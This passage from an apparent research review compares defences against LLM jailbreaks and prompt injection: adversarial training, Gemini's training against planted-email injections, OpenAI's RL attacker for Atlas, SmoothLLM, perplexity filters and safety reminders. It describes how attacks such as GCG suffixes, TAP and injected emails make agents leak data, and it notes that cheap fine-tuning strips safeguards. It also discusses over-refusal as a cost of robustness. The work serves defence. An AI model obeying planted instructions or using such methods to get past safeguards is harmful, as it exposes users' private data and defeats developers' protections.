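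Experiments on open models give conflicting results on how well this would protect against suffixes. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with a loss like CAPO's but no attacks, GCG succeeded about as often as before. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse, using fixed examples, and cut GCG's successes by four-fifths. But their training also used an away term and a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and a customer cannot add either to a supervised tuning job. A customer would have to test the tuned model to find out which result applies.

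Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts somewhat more during the job because the model learns from its own current answers, although the prompts are still those in the file. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the program samples many answers to each prompt and favours the best ones. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* likewise describes a sampling phase and a training phase.

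OpenAI warns that this method can't help with a task on which the model never succeeds. A defender therefore can't use it against attacks that work every time, because the model never produces a refusal for the program to reward. OpenAI also advises customers to avoid tasks where a lucky guess can earn a high reward. If every prompt in the file were harmful, the model could score well by always refusing, so the customer would also need harmless prompts and a scoring rule that penalises refusing them.

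### Who can still buy fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its service. OpenAI gives the following dates:

- From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start.
- From July 2, organisations that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create jobs.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to create jobs either.

Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. A customer who trained extra refusals into one of these models will lose that training when the model shuts down, and will not be able to repeat it on the model's successor through this service.

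Google still offered tuning in the summer of 2026. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a service much like OpenAI's, and its *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example base model. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, continuous tuning and reinforcement learning together give Google's customers most of what they would need for the slow, query-based form of adversarial training.

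Another obstacle is that a defender's training file has to contain harmful requests, which providers screen for. Microsoft says in its March 2025 documentation that a fine-tuning job on its Azure cloud service fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI has a similar check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes an error message for files rejected over "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies".

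Such an example should be acceptable if its target answer is a refusal, but it isn't clear whether the filters check for this. The customer in the forum post said that the rejected data was harmless and that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged none of it. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a customer who wants to submit hundreds of jailbreaks, even paired with refusals, should first ask whether the provider will accept them.

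### Fine-tuning the defence out again

Anyone who can train a defence into a model can also remove it with further training. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised tests on two models with ordinary safety training. Fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples overrode many of the models' safeguards, and cost $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The models then accepted a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds not in the examples, so the fine-tuning seems to have weakened refusals in general.

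Neither model had been trained with R2D2 or CAT, and undoing those methods could take more examples. But there is no strong reason to expect either method to withstand retraining. Their training never simulates an attacker who changes the weights, so the loss doesn't reward a model for being hard to retrain. The unbounded embedding attack also showed that the CAT models still contained harmful answers that could be recovered.

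Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of fine-tuning, which they say largely suppresses unwanted capabilities instead of removing them. They cite earlier work that compared fine-tuning to a wrapper around abilities that stay much the same. Their own experiments offer some hope that latent adversarial training, which trains a model against shifted vectors, can change those abilities more. When they added latent attacks to methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, the model needed substantially more examples to relearn it. An attacker can still retrain the model by using more examples, and this result concerns forgotten knowledge, so it may not hold for refusals.

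When weights are open, an attacker may not need to remove the defence. The ordinary version of Zephyr, for example, is as easy to download as the one trained with R2D2, and it answers most harmful requests under attack. An attacker who starts from the defended version can search for attacks with full access to its gradients. Shah and colleagues note that image classifiers are still easy to fool this way after more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. Adversarial training of an open-weight model therefore mainly protects a company that runs the model as a service from users who can only type prompts, and does little against people who run the model themselves.

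Closed models with a fine-tuning service share part of this problem, since a customer could use the service to weaken a defence that the developer had trained in. Microsoft screens the training data, then tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) introduces an AI agent that audits fine-tuning for signs of an attack, but reports that subtle, unintended damage from harmless training data remains hard to detect. A company that tunes a defended model on its own customer-service records could therefore weaken the defence accidentally, and would have to repeat the attack tests on the tuned model to find out.

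## Closed commercial models: what developers train and what customers can add

Google and OpenAI have described training their closed models on automatically generated attacks. Their most detailed accounts are about prompt injection, which differs from a suffix jailbreak in who the attacker is and what the model should do.

### Prompt injection

In a suffix jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model should refuse. Prompt injection involves a third party who plants instructions in what the model reads while it is helping an innocent user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one of which tells the assistant to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. An assistant with a tool for sending email may do so.

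Refusal training doesn't prevent this. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that a perfectly safe model could still obey the planted text, because sending an email is a legitimate request. Refusing would also be the wrong response, since the user still wants the summary. The model has to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's, so training needs a target answer other than the stock apology used in CAT.

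The two attacks can still use the same search methods. An attacker can add an optimised string of gibberish to either a planted instruction or a harmful request.

### How Google trains Gemini on attacks

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the best-documented account of adversarial training in a commercial model. In their tests, Gemini has a conversation containing a private item, such as a passport number, and then retrieves an email or calendar entry that contains a prompt injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the item to the attacker.

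The attacker doesn't know what a conversation contains, so a single injection has to work in many different conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unseen conversations in which the best injection works. An ASR of 90% means that one malicious email would succeed in nine out of ten conversations. This is worse than a 90% ASR in the jailbreak tests, where each request usually gets its own attack.

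The team built four attack generators.

| Generator | What it learns from Gemini | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | Probability of the malicious call | One model writes injections and another suggests improvements |
| Beam Search | Probability of the malicious call | Adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that help |
| TAP | The answer only | Branches into several rewrites and keeps those that bring the answer closest to the malicious call |
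| Linear Generation | The answer only | A model adapts earlier successful injections to new situations |

Beam Search is the closest to GCG, but it doesn't use gradients. The team tried GCG but dropped it after early tests, because Beam Search was more efficient at finding injections that worked across different prompts. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the first three generators reached an ASR above 70% in every scenario, and a highly successful injection cost the attacker less than $10.

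To train Gemini 2.5, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They created a large set of conversations with different tools, topics and private items.
2. They used Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP to find injections that worked, then had Linear Generation turn these into many thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept the answers in which the attack now failed.
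4. A separate classifier removed any answer that didn't fit the user's original request.
5. They fine-tuned the model to give the remaining answers without the warning.

They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the written answers from steps 3 and 4. Those answers came from the model itself, which kept the training targets close to how it already writes. The team hoped this would limit damage to the model's ordinary performance.

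Shi and colleagues use "adversarial training" loosely to mean any training on adversarial data. They describe a fine-tuning procedure that uses attacks collected before the weight updates begin, so it is closer to MART's rounds of training than to R2D2.

### What the training achieved

The team then ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table compares the attack success rates (ASR) for Gemini 2.5 and the undefended Gemini 2.0 when the attacker tries to obtain a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

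| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points, from 89% to 42%. As with R2D2, the effect depended on the type of attack. Random tokens almost stopped working, even with a tool the model hadn't trained on, but a fluent injection from TAP still worked in 19 out of 20 calendar conversations.

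The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is a different, more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability made the fluent attacks more effective, since a model that follows instructions better also follows planted ones better. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data would have isolated the effect, but they report no such control.

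The new searches also show that the model was not generally robust, which a test with old attacks would have missed. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%. These prompts used five tools from outside the training data, so on its own the result looked like strong evidence of general robustness.

The warning from step 3 did better than the training in one comparison. When the team left the warning in the prompt of the undefended Gemini 2.0, a TAP attack adapted to it succeeded in 10.8% of calendar conversations. In the same scenario, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.5, which had the training, 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. The training was meant to make the model behave as if the warning were there, but against TAP with an unfamiliar tool it mostly failed. However, the warning also tells the model not to share private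 data even when the user wants it shared. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple tests, which involve a single malicious call, better than longer attacks.

Their report disputes the idea that adversarial training always makes a model less useful. It cites an adversarially trained version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that scored 1392 on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, which matched other leading models. The score rules out serious damage to conversation, but it doesn't measure how often the model ignores legitimate instructions in an email, the mistake this training would be most likely to cause. It also compares Gemini with competitors instead of with the same model before the training.

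### OpenAI's browser agent and later models

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a training loop that comes closer to the min-max formula. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for injections that make the agent take harmful actions.

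Before committing to an injection, the attacker can send it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again several times. OpenAI says the attacker found harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's published example, a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

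OpenAI then trains the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. This training produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI had delivered to all Atlas users by December 2025. OpenAI lists white-box access first among its advantages over outside attackers, but the post describes access to the agent's reasoning, which users can't see, and doesn't mention gradients. The post gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it shows that OpenAI uses adversarial training in a product but not how well the training works.

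OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques for robustness. The refusal rate on attacks doesn't measure how many legitimate security questions the model also refuses.

OpenAI says it has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. That makes sense if greater robustness brings more over-refusal, because most users avoid the extra refusals.

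### R2D2 and CAT in commercial use

Neither the Gemini report nor the Atlas post reports using R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training. Google's researchers know of the latter two, since Shi and colleagues describe them in their review of other research. The new robustness techniques that OpenAI mentions could be methods of this kind or entirely different ones. These accounts therefore provide no evidence that a commercial model was trained with R2D2 or CAT, though companies don't publish everything they do in training.

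R2D2 refused more than half of one set of harmless commands, and such over-refusal is a reason for caution about adversarial training. Shi and colleagues don't offer it as a reason to avoid the method. They treat ordinary usefulness as a critical requirement but say that a developer who makes a concerted effort can preserve it.

The computation needed to find attacks is a less convincing reason. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many requests. This is about 5,500 times the computation of R2D2's published run. The figure covers the search for jailbreaks, which a company may use only for testing, and a step of R2D2 would take far more computation on a frontier model than on a 7-billion-weight model. Still, OpenAI clearly has the computing power to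 generate attacks on a large scale. We don't know how much computation a full run of R2D2 or CAT would take on such a model.

The developers say that adversarial training is not enough on its own. Shi and colleagues say it protects against known attacks, but that nobody can quantify its effect on unknown ones. Shah and colleagues say it is no "silver bullet". They present latent adversarial training as a more general method, but as part of a research agenda, not as a description of how Google trains Gemini. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers that check for misuse and later detection of abusive accounts. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations, which also requires white-box access.

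Classifiers may give developers less reason to use a method like R2D2. A developer can update a filter without retraining the main model, and a filter that wrongly blocks one request doesn't change how the model answers others. This is plausible, but neither company gives it as a reason for leaving out R2D2 or CAT. The closest thing to a stated technical reason is the Google team's preference for Beam Search over GCG.

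### SmoothLLM: perturb and vote

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM for people who can't change the model. It relies on the fragility of optimised suffixes, which often stop working when a few of their characters change. A request in ordinary language usually still makes sense despite a few typing errors.

For each incoming prompt, SmoothLLM does the following:

1. It makes N copies and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. It can replace scattered characters, insert extra ones or overwrite one continuous stretch.
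2. It sends all the copies to the model.
3. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of them at random. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

Suppose N is 5 and the prompt contains a GCG suffix. If four of the altered copies draw refusals and one gets a harmful answer, the majority decides and the user sees a refusal. SmoothLLM doesn't need to detect the suffix or find where it begins.

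The benefit of voting depends on how often a single altered copy still works. The next table gives the chance that a majority of copies work, assuming the program alters each one independently.

| Chance that one copy works | 1 copy | 5 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 75% |

Adding more copies strengthens the defence if most of them fail to jailbreak the model, but weakens it if most still work, because the defence follows the majority vote.

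Robey and colleagues also prove a formula for the chance of stopping an attack, assuming that a suffix fails whenever at least k of its characters change. For a 168-character prompt with a 95-character suffix, the averages for their Llama 2 attacks, the attack will fail on about 99% of copies if SmoothLLM replaces 8 characters and k is 2. The formula is reliable only if the assumption about k holds. That assumption describes fragile gibberish and doesn't apply to a persuasive paragraph that remains readable with eight typing errors.

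In tests of SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against undefended Vicuna and about half against undefended Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at scattered positions. With two copies, which take one extra query, and 10% of the characters changed, the rates were 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2. A tie counts as safe, so with two copies the attack has to work on both.

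These rates may be somewhat too high, because heavily altered prompts sometimes drew confused replies, which several common judges count as jailbreaks.

An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM might search for a suffix that still works against it. Robey and colleagues tried this by optimising suffixes against a simplified version of the defence, because GCG can't compute gradients through random changes to characters. The new suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that SmoothLLM is robust, but they didn't optimise against SmoothLLM itself, and a different search might do better.

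### What SmoothLLM costs

With ten copies, the service runs the model ten times for every prompt. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with GCG, which needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. But an attacker can reuse a suffix, and SmoothLLM needs the extra copies even for harmless prompts. With nine extra queries per prompt, SmoothLLM exceeds GCG's total after about 28,400 prompts, which a busy service might receive within minutes.

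Altering the text also makes the answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote detects no jailbreak. They report similar robustness against GCG and PAIR. But as described, the rule should undo the defence. A GCG suffix normally fails on the altered copies, so the vote would detect no jailbreak and the program would answer the original prompt, where the suffix still works. The description probably omits a check on that final answer, and a customer who implemented it literally would have little protection.

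SmoothLLM helps less against attacks written in natural language. With SmoothLLM, the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The average reduction across four models was 60%. SmoothLLM may stop some PAIR prompts because they can depend on exact phrasing.

### Perplexity filters and safety instructions

A perplexity filter detects text that is improbable according to a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token in a prompt (the geometric mean). If that probability is 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it is 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. The customer can calculate perplexity with any small open model and block prompts above a chosen limit.

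Robey and colleagues found that such a filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks but reduced PAIR's success by only 32% on average. In the Gemini tests, Shi and colleagues set their filter to block 1% of harmless texts, an error rate they considered high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, without being adapted to the filter. Injections from TAP and Actor-Critic are ordinary prose, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect.

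Customers can also add prompt instructions that remind the model to refuse harmful requests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared this with three other defences on two open-weight models. The tests used ten prompts that disguised the request, for example in code, and ten that asked the model to play a role. The table gives the ASR.

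| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Safety reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% |
| "Perplexity" filter | 50% | 45% |

Niloy and Rahaman call these results provisional because of the judge, which searches for refusal phrases. It recognises "can't" with a straight apostrophe but not a curly one. In their larger experiment without defences, at least 80 of the 472 answers it counted as successes were refusals, 49 of them from Llama 3.1. A reminder that only changed how refusals were worded could therefore lower the measured success rate.

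The sample is also very small. The 10% for Mistral is two successes in 20, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 30%, and the apparent harm from paraphrasing is a difference of two prompts. Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how often the reminder makes the models refuse harmless requests, and they tested no optimised suffixes. Their "perplexity" filter counts unusual characters and signs of encoding without calculating token probabilities, so its failure isn't evidence of how well real perplexity filters work.

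The Gemini report offers better evidence that added instructions can work, and that their position matters. Instructions with examples of injections, placed before the retrieved text, barely reduced the ASR. The warning that held an adapted TAP attack to a 10.8% ASR came after the text. A customer building a chatbot could likewise put a reminder after the user's message, but the Gemini tests concern injections, so the reminder's effect on jailbreaks would need separate testing.

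### Training the model or guarding its text

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, lists 20 defences. All seven that fine-tune the target model need white-box access, and developers have to repeat the fine-tuning for each model. Most of the others add computation whenever someone uses the model. The following table divides the defences discussed here the same way.

| Defence | What it changes | Who pays, and when | Against natural-language attacks |
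|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model's weights | The developer, during training | Depends on the attacks in training, and often weaker than against suffixes |
| SmoothLLM | The prompt, in several copies | The customer, on every prompt | Partial, and fails if most altered copies still work |
| Perplexity filter | Nothing, but blocks some prompts | The customer, a small amount per prompt | Misses fluent text |
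| Safety instructions | The prompt | The customer, a few tokens per prompt | Sometimes effective, but can also block legitimate requests |

The customer's defences work best against strange strings of tokens, where the developer's training already tends to work best. A perplexity filter added to a model like Gemini 2.5 would mostly catch attacks like those Beam Search generates, which the model already resists. A customer gains more by adding a defence that covers a weakness in the training, as the warning did for TAP.

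Customers can also choose defences that suit their own use of the model. A developer has to train one model for everyone, including people with legitimate reasons to share private data or ask about dangerous subjects. A company whose chatbot only answers questions about train times can add strict instructions and block all other requests, with little loss to its users.

### How closed models hold up in 2026

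Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three closed Anthropic models using only query access. The test used 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified it as successful. The fixed disguises in the table include codes, ciphers and standard role-play templates.

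| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP (persuasive rewrites) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR, on part of the requests | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The fixed disguises almost never worked anymore in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language still succeeded, and TAP needed little effort to do so. Its search ran for at most three rounds, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first. An attacker who ran more rounds would probably succeed more often.

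Some of the apparent robustness comes from empty replies. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and PAP prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. An empty reply still stops the attack, but a model that often returns nothing may also do so for harmless requests, which the test didn't include.

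Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, by a particularly large margin under PAP. Franco cautions that it was tested with a different attacker model, so a stronger attacker could explain part of the change. The paper argues against this explanation partly on the grounds that the gap between the two Fable models disappears under TAP when empty replies are ignored, but its own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also swap places if only one or two judges have to count a reply as a jailbreak. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every judging rule.

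None of the attacks used an optimised suffix, so the near-zero rates for fixed disguises aren't evidence of resistance to GCG, which adapts to the model. Outsiders also can't tell which part of a model's training, or which filter around it, stopped a given attack. Anthropic could find out by testing versions of a model with and without a particular training step, which requires the weights.
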